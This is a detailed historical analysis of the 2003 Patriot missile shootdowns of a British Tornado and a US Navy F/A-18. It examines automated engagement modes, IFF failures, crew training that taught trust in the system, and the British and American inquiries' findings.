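# The 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the training that taught crews to trust the system

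## How a Patriot battery works and what its crew decides

The Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard. The military calls this fratricide. Both times the system reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and a trained crew had the power to stop the shot. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss listed training among the contributory factors, because the US Army had taught its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). How much that training mattered depends on what a Patriot crew decides, which is less than an outsider might expect.

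### The battery and its crew

Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon, and only later versions could also engage ballistic and cruise missiles. The Army started work on the concept in 1961, according to *Patriot*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The battery is the unit that fires the missiles. It has a radar, up to eight launchers, generators, radio masts, and a control van, which the Army calls the Engagement Control Station, all carried on trucks and trailers. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter in a 2000 Army handbook, each launcher holds either four of the older PAC-2 missiles, which explode close to the target, or sixteen of the newer PAC-3, which hit it directly. The radar steers its beam electronically, so its flat antenna does not turn. During the air battle, the control van is the only part of the battery with people in it, according to *Operations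 and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual for Patriot battalions.

Three people sit in the van. The tactical control officer, usually one of the battery's platoon leaders, and the tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, each have a console, and a third soldier runs the radios. Under the manual, the assistant starts and monitors engagements, while the officer makes sure that the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides that took the crew roles from a newspaper interview, the officer identifies the track (an object the radar is following, shown as a symbol on the screen) and decides whether to engage it, while the assistant supplies information and fires the missile. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since in both the assistant carries out the engagement and the officer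 is responsible for what the battery fires at.

Each battery answers to a battalion command post, or Information and Coordination Central, a similar van that coordinates up to six batteries. It has no radar of its own. Its computer merges the batteries' tracks into one picture, and its crew relays orders from higher headquarters. The tactical director, whose position is equivalent to the control officer's, handles identification, for instance when two batteries identify the same object differently. The director's assistant handles engagements and can choose which battery should fire. A battery that loses its link to the command post can still fight, but its crew can see much less of the sky.

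### One track, from detection to intercept

The 1987 manual gives a detailed public account of how Patriot gets from a radar echo to a launch. It came out a year before the first upgrade against ballistic missiles, and the Army left out the numerical weights and other classified values. It is a guide to the system's logic, but the exact software of 2003 will have differed. The 2000 handbook gives a much shorter sequence in the same order.

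Much of the human judgement comes before any target appears. The crews, or the battalion on their behalf, enter the places to defend and their priority, the corridors friendly aircraft should use, the zones they should avoid, and the criteria for calling something hostile. The computer then applies these entries to every track faster than a person could.

The computer does almost all of the detection. Software sweeps the radar beam through the battery's sector. When the radar has a stable track, the computer reports it to the command post, which tries to match it with tracks from other batteries. If there is a match, the battery receives any information the others have about the object's identity. The crew can narrow the search, drop a track or switch the radar off, but the U.S. Army advised crews against changing the search sector in normal operation.

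The next two steps, classification and identification, are easily confused. Classification is the system's automatic judgement of what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification is the judgement of whose it is. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot classifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a radio challenge. For identification, the 1987 software kept a running score. A track gained points for friendly behaviour, such as flying in a safe corridor, and lost them for hostile signs, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer used the total to label the track as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The software had separate sets of points for peacetime, rising tension and war. An operator could overrule the label, but the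 manual recommended automatic identification as faster, more reliable and more consistent than identification by a person.

The radio challenge is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. Of the five modes, the two that matter most here are Mode 1, which is unencrypted and was used by all coalition aircraft in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. If an aircraft gives a valid Mode 4 reply, the computer labels it a "true friend", even over an operator's contrary label, though the operator can then revoke it. A missing reply is much less conclusive, because an enemy missile does not reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed. The battery also cannot use a mode unless it has the right codes loaded.

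The computer's authority to fire on a track also depends on the weapons control status, an order from higher command. Under "weapons free" the automatic mode can engage both hostile and unknown tracks, under "weapons tight" only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" none, although an operator can still engage a hostile track by hand. For each eligible track, the computer calculates whether the track threatens a defended place and how many seconds remain before a launch would be too late. It ranks the threats in a queue, which it recalculates every second. The battery itself counts as a defended place only if someone has entered it as one.

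In semi-automatic mode, the assistant works down the queue and presses a switch to engage each target. In automatic mode, the computer launches when its countdown reaches zero. The 1987 software let the battalion set a review period of up to 30 seconds, in which a person could hold fire or change the track's identity. Before launch in either mode, the computer picks a launcher and makes a final IFF check. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid Mode 1 reply puts it on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment is out of action, the computer skips this check and continues the engagement.

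After launch, the computer steers the missile towards the target. A PAC-2 missile picks up radar energy reflected from the target and relays its measurements to the van, where the computer calculates course corrections. A PAC-3 uses its own seeker for the final approach. The crew's only remaining decision is whether to abort the missile in flight.

Bertuccelli estimates that detecting a launch takes roughly 20 seconds, verifying and identifying the target takes the crew 10 to 60 seconds, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes 20 seconds. These are a student's estimates, but the second is consistent with the British inquiry's finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. By the time the crew must decide, the system has already labeled the target on the screen, and the crew's job is mostly to look for a reason to doubt that label.

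### Where the automatic mode came from

If the crew does nothing, Patriot launches in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) regards the step from semi-automatic to automatic as much bigger than it sounds. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns. He considers semi-automatic Patriot only a little more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it, but automatic Patriot a break with everything the air defence branch was used to. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement once it was under way.

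Hawley once asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where the logic for the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone had given permission to start, the computer ran the battle, and the tolerance for error there was very high. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous air, where there are many more chances to mistake one thing for another. Hawley calls the borrowed logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. This account of the logic's origin rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation, but the mismatch between the two settings would be a problem wherever the logic had come from.

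Hawley recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot, in January 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Yet in its manual of February 1987, the Army called automatic the "preferred engagement mode" because it expected future wars to be intense, though it left the choice to each unit's standing procedures. The guidance may have changed in those three years, or the manual may reflect a school of thought that Hawley also remembers, which favoured the automatic mode from the start. Either way, the Army had published a preference for automatic operation before Patriot first faced a ballistic missile in combat.

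Ballistic missiles made that preference much harder to resist. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket that burns its engine only at the start of its flight and then falls towards its target along a fixed arc. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes such missiles as perhaps the most alarming air threat outside Europe, cheap enough to be nicknamed the "poor man's air force" and able to carry chemical or nuclear warheads. They also leave crews very little time, and Bertuccelli puts the flight of an Iraqi Al Samoud at three to four minutes. Hawley, a critic of the automatic mode, accepts that these engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to run step by step, and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. Another reason for the preference was that one missed warhead could kill far more people than one mistaken shot at an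 aircraft.

### Supervising a machine

Psychologists call the crew's remaining job supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level one the computer gives no help, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the operator. Semi-automatic Patriot looks like level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic Patriot looks like level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto. The crew's task is different at level six, because to use a veto well they must already know what is happening around them when the countdown starts. Hawley and colleagues warn that supervisors of automated systems tend to lose this awareness, along with the skills they would need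 to take over.

Automation bias, a separate idea, means accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Hawley calls unwarranted trust in automation and over-reliance on it "automation misuse". A crew can fall into this in either mode, so the mode alone does not show how much a human decided. In semi-automatic mode, an assistant who presses the switch every time a hostile symbol reaches the top of the queue has authorised each shot but added no judgement of their own.

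### From the 1991 war to the 2003 deployment

Patriot first fought ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Analysts dispute how well it did, and Bertuccelli quotes the MIT professor Theodore Postol as putting the intercept rate at "possibly even 0%". The Army considered the war a triumph for Patriot, and as late as 2005 Hawley and colleagues still cited it as a dramatic demonstration of what automated engagement could do. Hawley later argued that this success made the Army complacent and led to unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports during the war of near misses with friendly aircraft, which Hawley blames on classification and identification errors, but no actual fratricide that would have forced the Army to address the problem. Hawley had opposed using the automatic mode against aircraft since the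 1980s, so this is not a neutral account. But it is consistent with how the Army developed Patriot, which it kept upgrading against ballistic missiles until defending against them was the system's main job by 2003.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the 2003 deployment included up to 40 American fire units (in effect, batteries) and 22 from four allied countries. Their task was to stop tactical ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, and friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

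Crews did have a right of self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions. A Patriot radar is a powerful transmitter, and in the 1987 manual the cable joining it to the control van is only 38 metres long, so a missile aimed at the radar also threatens the crew in the van. Since the batteries were not there to fight aircraft, a crew had little reason to fire on one unless the system reported a missile where there was none. It reported an anti-radiation missile in the Tornado shootdown and a ballistic missile in the F/A-18 shootdown.

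## The Tornado shootdown: what the British and American inquiries found

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a bombing mission near Baghdad. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was piloting the second aircraft, ZG710, with Flight Lieutenant David Williams as navigator. At 2348 GMT (0248 on 23 March in Kuwait), an American Patriot missile hit ZG710 and killed both men instantly.

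The Ministry of Defence's six-page summary of the RAF board of inquiry, issued in May 2004, is the fullest public account. The board worked in parallel with US Army investigators. It had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from British and American personnel, so it could reconstruct the actions of both the Tornado and Patriot crews.

### From the descent to the launch

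Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start, and it worked. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, Main and Williams ran their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. Main then began descending towards the base from 23,000 feet, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The aircraft had reached 17,938 feet when the missile struck.

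The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system picked up the Tornado. It appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery challenged the track by IFF and got no answer. The crew launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The ministry does not say whether the system was in automatic or semi-automatic mode, but it describes the launch as the crew's own act.

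The IFF challenge was a poor check on the symbol because the computer also counts a missing reply when it classifies a track as a hostile missile. The missing reply therefore helped to produce the symbol and then seemed to confirm it. The crew could follow every step correctly and still have no independent evidence about what was flying towards them.

### Why the mistake was likely

The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them. Several overlap.

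The classification criteria were very broad. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent into Ali Al Salem also fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement did not catch the error, because the crew's right to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile in practice covered anything the computer had classified as one. The board called the rules "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft.

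The battery also had poor communications. It had arrived in Kuwait only a month earlier, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had proper voice and data links. The board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. If the crew had known that their track was one of a pair and that the other aircraft was friendly, they would have had a strong reason to hesitate.

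The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1. The board believed that the battery's isolation might have made the codes harder to obtain, and concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. However, UPI reported that the IFF on the Tornado, ZG710, had lost all power. If so, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either, and loading the codes would have made no difference that night. The missing codes were still a danger to any aircraft whose Mode 4 alone had failed.

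The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. It considered a power failure the most likely explanation but never proved it. It ruled out external damage and concluded that Williams had not switched the equipment off, by accident or on purpose. Some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning, which would explain why neither man knew. The board was firmest about this factor because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

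Other people could have noticed the fault. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it did not report or log a problem with ZG710. According to UPI, radar units tracking the raid said afterwards that the Tornado's IFF had not worked after takeoff.

ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the planners had set these without allowing for the position of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. Command was also split between an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which coordinated the airspace, and the land commander in Kuwait, who held operational command of the Patriots. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew, Main and Williams, thought theirs was working and so had no reason to use it. The board also found the instructions for flying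 without IFF misleading. The ministry does not explain how, and the crew did not know they were flying without IFF, so this is the hardest of the eight factors to connect to their deaths.

### What the board found about training

In its paragraph on firing doctrine and training, the ministry criticised the Army for teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also criticised this crew's training for concentrating on recognising generic threats and neglecting both the particular threats in Iraq and the identification of false alarms.

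The habits make sense when the symbol is right, because a crew who wait for certainty about an anti-radiation missile may not survive. But waiting helps when the symbol is wrong, because the computer keeps reassessing a track as new radar data comes in. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, ZG710 "would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed". Presumably an aircraft that levels off or turns towards a runway stops looking like a missile diving at a radar. Training crews to engage early therefore removed the only remedy that didn't depend on a working IFF, a data link or a decision by someone outside the van.

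Knowing more about Iraq's weapons might have prompted the crew to ask what could have fired an anti-radiation missile at them. UPI pointed out that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, which made such an attack unlikely. According to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. The crew could not have known that on the third day of the air strikes, so it would be unfair to judge them by it. But before they deployed, their instructors could have told them which weapons Iraq had and how it might deliver them.

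Practice on false alarms would have taught crews what a software mistake looks like on the screen and what to do in the next half minute if they suspect one. A crew can know that the software makes mistakes without knowing either of these things. If every missile symbol in training stands for a missile, the fastest crew is always the best crew, and nobody learns to question the symbols.

The ministry described the crew as "fully trained", but The Times called them inexperienced, and Flight International (2004) described them as newly trained operators who should have received better instruction. At the Oxford inquest, the coroner Andrew Walker recorded that the crew had been inadequately trained (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). He also criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path and called the deaths "entirely avoidable".

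These descriptions are consistent if "fully trained" means that the crew had completed the training the Army required. In that case, the fault lay in what the Army required, and more hours of the same course would have made the crew faster at doing what they did that night.

The board made twelve recommendations, of which the ministry printed five, and the commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command added three. These eight published recommendations call for research into how the Tornado's IFF fails, a cockpit warning for every type of failure, an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and closer coordination of airspace. None covers the training of Patriot crews, over which the RAF had no say. The closest are requests that two American boards receive the full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans do about their own recommendations.

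### What Central Command concluded

US Central Command announced the result of its own investigation in a news release. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said a failure in the Tornado's IFF had caused the Patriot system to misidentify the jet. They said the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

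The British board agreed with the Americans that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules. Central Command's public statement attributes the shootdown only to a broken IFF and a mistaken but permissible shot. The British board also examined why the procedures allowed such a shot, and found fault with the software, the rules, the training and the deployment of the battery, as well as with British equipment and instructions.

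If anything, the finding of no negligence makes the training more suspect. The crew followed the rules and still killed two allies, so the explanation has to lie in what others had given them to work with. Hawley takes this view, arguing that the Tornado shot was a permissible act of self-defence and that the crew did what the Army had trained them to do.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the American side is a news release. The American board's report is classified, and Central Command's summary of a long investigation may not reflect everything the investigators found. Training is missing from both that summary and the short statement in which Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister, announced the British board's findings to Parliament. Caplin named three contributory factors: the failed IFF, the wide classification criteria and the weak rules of engagement.

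### How long the crew had

Published accounts put the time available at about one minute, under ten seconds or three minutes. Much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things, but the rest matters for the finding on training.

The Ministry of Defence stated that the crew "had about one minute to decide whether to engage", though they may have decided sooner. The ministry does not explain what set this limit. The Times also gave 60 seconds, and added that the aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", when the missile struck. That cannot be right for a Tornado coming in to land, because 16 miles a minute is 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound. Somebody at the briefing or the newspaper may have confused the time available to decide with the flying time.

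The figure of under ten seconds comes from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had handled human factors in the system. The review gives the Tornado as an example of how little time crews have to decide whether to engage ballistic missiles, although the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley cites no source, but Hawley's team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, so the number may come from a classified report. It could be the time the crew took between seeing the symbol and firing, which would be compatible with the British figure of one minute, but this is a guess that nothing public confirms.

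An article on The Cove gives three minutes as the time from the Tornado's classification as a missile to its destruction. That includes the repeated IFF challenge and the Patriot missile's flight as well as the crew's decision. The article also says the crew had about one minute to decide, so its author evidently saw no conflict between the two figures. It cites no source for the three minutes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an argument for a minimum five-second delay before AI-enabled weapons fire, uses Hawley's ten-second figure differently, for the whole interval from detecting the target to hitting it. An interval that short is close to impossible. The ministry found that the Tornado began to match the missile criteria as it started its descent, and by the time it was hit it had lost about 5,000 feet. To lose that much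 height in ten seconds, it would have had to fall straight down at roughly 345 miles an hour.

The ministry's figure of one minute is the best estimate of the time available, since it comes from the people who investigated. The strength of the board's criticism depends on how much of that minute the crew used, which is unknown. If they fired within ten seconds, the training to engage early lost them about fifty seconds in which the track's classification might have changed, and the criticism is very strong. If they used nearly the whole minute, they had already waited about as long as they believed was safe, and a better-trained crew would have needed some other reason to hold fire.

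### McCarthy's reanalysis

Nearly a decade after the shootdown, McCarthy (2013) reanalysed the case in an MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. The thesis applies a method developed by McCarthy's supervisor, the engineer Nancy Leveson, that treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation is supposed to keep the level below it within safe limits, which it can do only with an accurate idea of what is happening there. The analyst works upwards from the accident, asking at each level which limit failed and why the people involved thought they were acting sensibly. McCarthy had little new evidence and relied mostly on the ministry's summary, but the thesis connects facts that the ministry listed separately.

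Many of the contributing factors stemmed partly from the missing data link. A battalion headquarters normally uses it to send its batteries IFF codes, identifications from other radars, and information about local threats that could narrow the missile criteria. The delayed shipment therefore contributed to the lack of Mode 1 codes, the poor view of the airspace and the overly broad criteria. The radio relay was no substitute in an emergency, because a crew who thought a missile was coming at them could hardly pass a question through another battery and get an answer in time.

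McCarthy argues that the headquarters could have used the relay beforehand to tell the crew to narrow the criteria, and that the crew could have entered the changes by hand. McCarthy cites no source for this detail. If it is correct, people in Kuwait could have fixed the broad criteria before the Tornado took off, without waiting for new software.

Commanders deliberately sent the battery into action in this condition. They needed it to protect ground troops from Iraqi missiles, and preferred a battery with a poor view of the sky to no battery. McCarthy could not establish whether anyone had considered how this would affect friendly aircraft.

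The analysis is most useful on what people believed. The Patriot crew thought Mode 4 would be enough to identify a friendly aircraft. Their battalion may have thought so too, which would explain why it let them operate alone. The Tornado crew believed their IFF was working, and their air wing, which had tested it on the ground, assumed the pilots would hear about any later fault. Everyone was relying on the same equipment, and each had some reason to think someone else would notice if it failed. McCarthy therefore calls for an investigation into why nobody reported the missing replies during the mission, which the ministry's summary does not explain.

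McCarthy finds that, higher up the chain of command, the land and air commands failed to coordinate their operations although they had liaison staff with each other, and that the joint headquarters in Qatar did not make them do so. McCarthy also points out that if the people who load IFF codes into an aircraft test them using the same codes, they can show that the equipment works but will never discover that the codes are wrong.

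The thesis is weaker on training. McCarthy holds the battalion headquarters responsible for not teaching the crew how to identify targets when cut off, and recommends that crews learn to judge a track's flight characteristics for themselves and override the computer when it is wrong. But the British board was describing how Patriot crews in general were trained, which one battalion would not have decided. McCarthy's account of the chain of command stops at the wartime headquarters and leaves out the Army schools that set the course. The proposed remedy is also incomplete. The computer misidentified the Tornado partly because of its flight path, so a crew looking at the same path would have needed to know how an Iraqi missile would have flown differently.

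McCarthy's account may also be unreliable on the battery's location. The thesis places it near Camp Doha in Kuwait, which the ministry mentions only as the land commander's base, while The Times places it on the border with Iraq.

### What one accident can show about training

An inquiry like the British one is well suited to establishing what a crew had learned and whether they acted on it, because investigators can interview the crew and their instructors and compare the answers with the recorded events. The Army taught crews to trust the system and fire early, and this crew's decision to trust it and fire closely matched that training.

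It is harder to show that different training would have saved the Tornado. The board argued that a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft, and that better training would have produced the delay. The ministry gives its reason for the first claim but treats the second as common sense. The crew had a missile symbol heading straight for them, no IFF reply, nobody they could ask in time, and rules that allowed them to shoot. Many people would fire in that position even if they had not been trained to act fast. Practice on false alarms might have made this crew wait, but a single engagement cannot show whether it would have, because there is no differently trained crew to compare them with.

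Calling training "contributory" also doesn't show how much it mattered. The board could state that a working IFF reply would have prevented the shot, but for training it could only give the probable effect of waiting. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the missed chance to wait look more obvious than it was. Hawley accuses an American board of this kind of hindsight in the F/A-18 case.

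The public findings on the Tornado do not include the number of false missile symbols that appeared on other crews' screens, or what those crews did about them. That information would help a great deal in judging how much the training contributed. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, according to figures McCarthy takes from the Defense Science Board. Other American crews had learned the same doctrine, but none of them shot down an aircraft they had mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. Perhaps they never saw a false missile symbol. If some did and held fire, the training was less decisive than the British board thought, and something about this battery, such as its isolation, mattered more.

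## The F/A-18 shootdown: a false missile track and a misunderstood order

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battalion shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The battalion had been seeing false missile symbols for weeks, and some Patriot crews held their fire when they saw such symbols during the war. The shootdown happened even though commanders had introduced a precaution against mistaken launches after the loss of the Tornado, and even though the batteries involved, unlike the one that hit the Tornado, were in contact with their command post.

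US Central Command released only a summary of its investigation, 20 months after White's death. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a spokeswoman said the delay occurred because General John Abizaid, the head of the command, had asked for a review of the findings. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television report, gave a much more detailed account ten months before the summary. Robert Riggs had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so the account of that night comes from unnamed Army sources. Hawley also explains what the officer who gave the fatal order meant by it.

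### False tracks before the shootdown

Riggs joined the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait before the invasion. One day soldiers in its operations centre were watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Other missile symbols matched nothing in the sky. One of the battalion's officers reported the problem to higher command every day. Riggs estimates that there were hundreds of false missile tracks during the war.

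A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion, but nobody warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes. The Army had put the report on a public website by mistake.

These crews did not believe the system was always right. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier in the control van told Riggs's team that he had at first wondered whether it was real. The crews lacked a reliable way to tell a false track from a true one, and they could not practise because Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not make the system reproduce the false tracks. The British board had criticised the Army for not training crews to identify false alarms. At least in this battalion, people had noticed that gap in training but did not know how to fill it.

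### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

In late March a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003). FlightGlobal (2004) dates the incident to 25 March, while most accounts put it on the 24th. Riggs, who was there, thought the explosion was an Iraqi mortar attack, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

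The Defense Science Board reported that the Americans in the aircraft had taken the battery for an enemy missile site. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes another F-16 pilot, who complained that Patriots were locking on to friendly jets "on a regular basis." He was glad that there was one fewer radar that could do so.

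According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Patriot crew took cover and left the system running automatically, and the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The magazine gives no source for this. If this is right, nobody was at the console to stop a launch, and the crew's training hardly mattered.

### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was shot down, according to Hawley, units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and classifying objects, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

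This arrangement kept the computer's speed against ballistic missiles while requiring a person to act before any missile was launched. However, the effect of an order to bring a launcher to ready depended on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, someone must still authorise the shot, but in automatic mode, with a hostile track already waiting, readying the launcher is the last step before launch.

The precaution therefore worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in and took the second look first. Anyone who understood "ready" in its everyday sense would plan to look after giving the order. The standby setting may also have used up the time for a second look, because the computer's countdown probably continued while the launchers could not fire. A battery might then launch almost as soon as a launcher became ready.

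### The night of 2 April

Just after midnight, White, who was 30, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. The Patriots near Karbala were defending the Army's 3rd Infantry Division, which was about 50 miles from Baghdad, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area, so its crews had good reason to take a missile symbol seriously.

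According to Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, a battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a battery closer to the front, which Riggs identifies as Echo Battery, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. Echo's screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and the symbol did not resemble any false track the crew had seen.

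The operators took one another's reports as confirmation, and Central Command found that they became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But the two batteries had the same kind of radar and software, and the command post had no radar of its own, so a fault common to Patriots could have misled all three.

Meanwhile an AWACS, an Air Force radar plane, was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly, according to an August 2003 letter by the commander of US naval forces in the region. Raytheon cited the letter in a lawsuit, and the judge summarised it in Stearns (2008), *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The British board thought that better communications might have saved the Tornado. In White's case, the connections between Patriots made the error more persuasive, but a connection to the AWACS would have been useful.

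The battalion's tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) identifies the missiles as two PAC-3s.

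The crew could have pressed a tab marked "track amplification data" for more information, including whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the Patriots were already leaving the launchers before anyone could check it. Navy officials told White's father that his son had reported two launches by radio and tried to evade the missiles. They hit in less than ten seconds. Echo's screens showed the supposed missile as destroyed, and the crew celebrated.

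Alpha Battery, about 100 miles farther south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18. The jet's symbol changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile, and the battery received orders to launch. The officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day Echo's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot on its own, but its officers did not trust the system enough to fire.

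### Trust in the track or confusion about the mode

The false missile track and the misunderstood order both contributed to the shootdown, but how much each mattered depends on what the tactical director intended. If Hawley is right, the director had not yet decided to fire. On that account, the director wanted launchers ready because of the false track, and readying them killed White because of confusion about the mode. More scepticism about missile symbols might not have helped, since a sceptical director might have given the same order and planned to check the track afterwards.

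Central Command described the decision differently. In the passage quoted by NBC News, the command post "had to quickly launch a countermissile", ordered the targeted battery to "launch status", and two missiles were launched. Nothing in that passage suggests a misunderstanding. If the staff had already decided to launch, the main error was believing the track, and the mode only affected how soon the missiles left. The Washington Post went further, reporting that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, but this looks like a simplification of the same passage.

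Hawley's account of the order is more plausible. It explains why an officer would ask for readiness when the aim was supposedly to fire, and it fits Central Command's otherwise unclear finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". Riggs's sources also said the order was to bring the launchers up, and that this started an automated launch. But Hawley does not say how anyone established the director's intention, and an officer facing an inquiry has reason to say that the launch was unintended. It is also impossible to know whether the second look would have saved White, because the director had two batteries reporting a missile, a predicted impact on one of them, and very little time.

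Alpha's decision not to fire is the best evidence that checking the data again could prevent a mistaken launch. Its officers had a missile symbol and an order to fire, and they still checked. Alpha and Echo presumably learned the same doctrine, so that doctrine did not make firing inevitable. However, Alpha was further to the rear and had more time. Echo's restraint the next day is weaker evidence, because fifteen missiles at once are less believable than one, and the crew may have heard by then that they had hit a friendly aircraft. The accounts of both episodes also rely on Riggs's unnamed sources.

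### The disagreement over the track

The Defense Science Board said that Patriot had classified the F/A-18 as an attacking ballistic missile, and Central Command also said that the batteries had misidentified the jet. On this view, the radar detected a real object and the system mislabeled it. Hawley says that there was no missile and that the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Patriot missiles flew towards a target that did not exist, and their seekers found White's jet instead.

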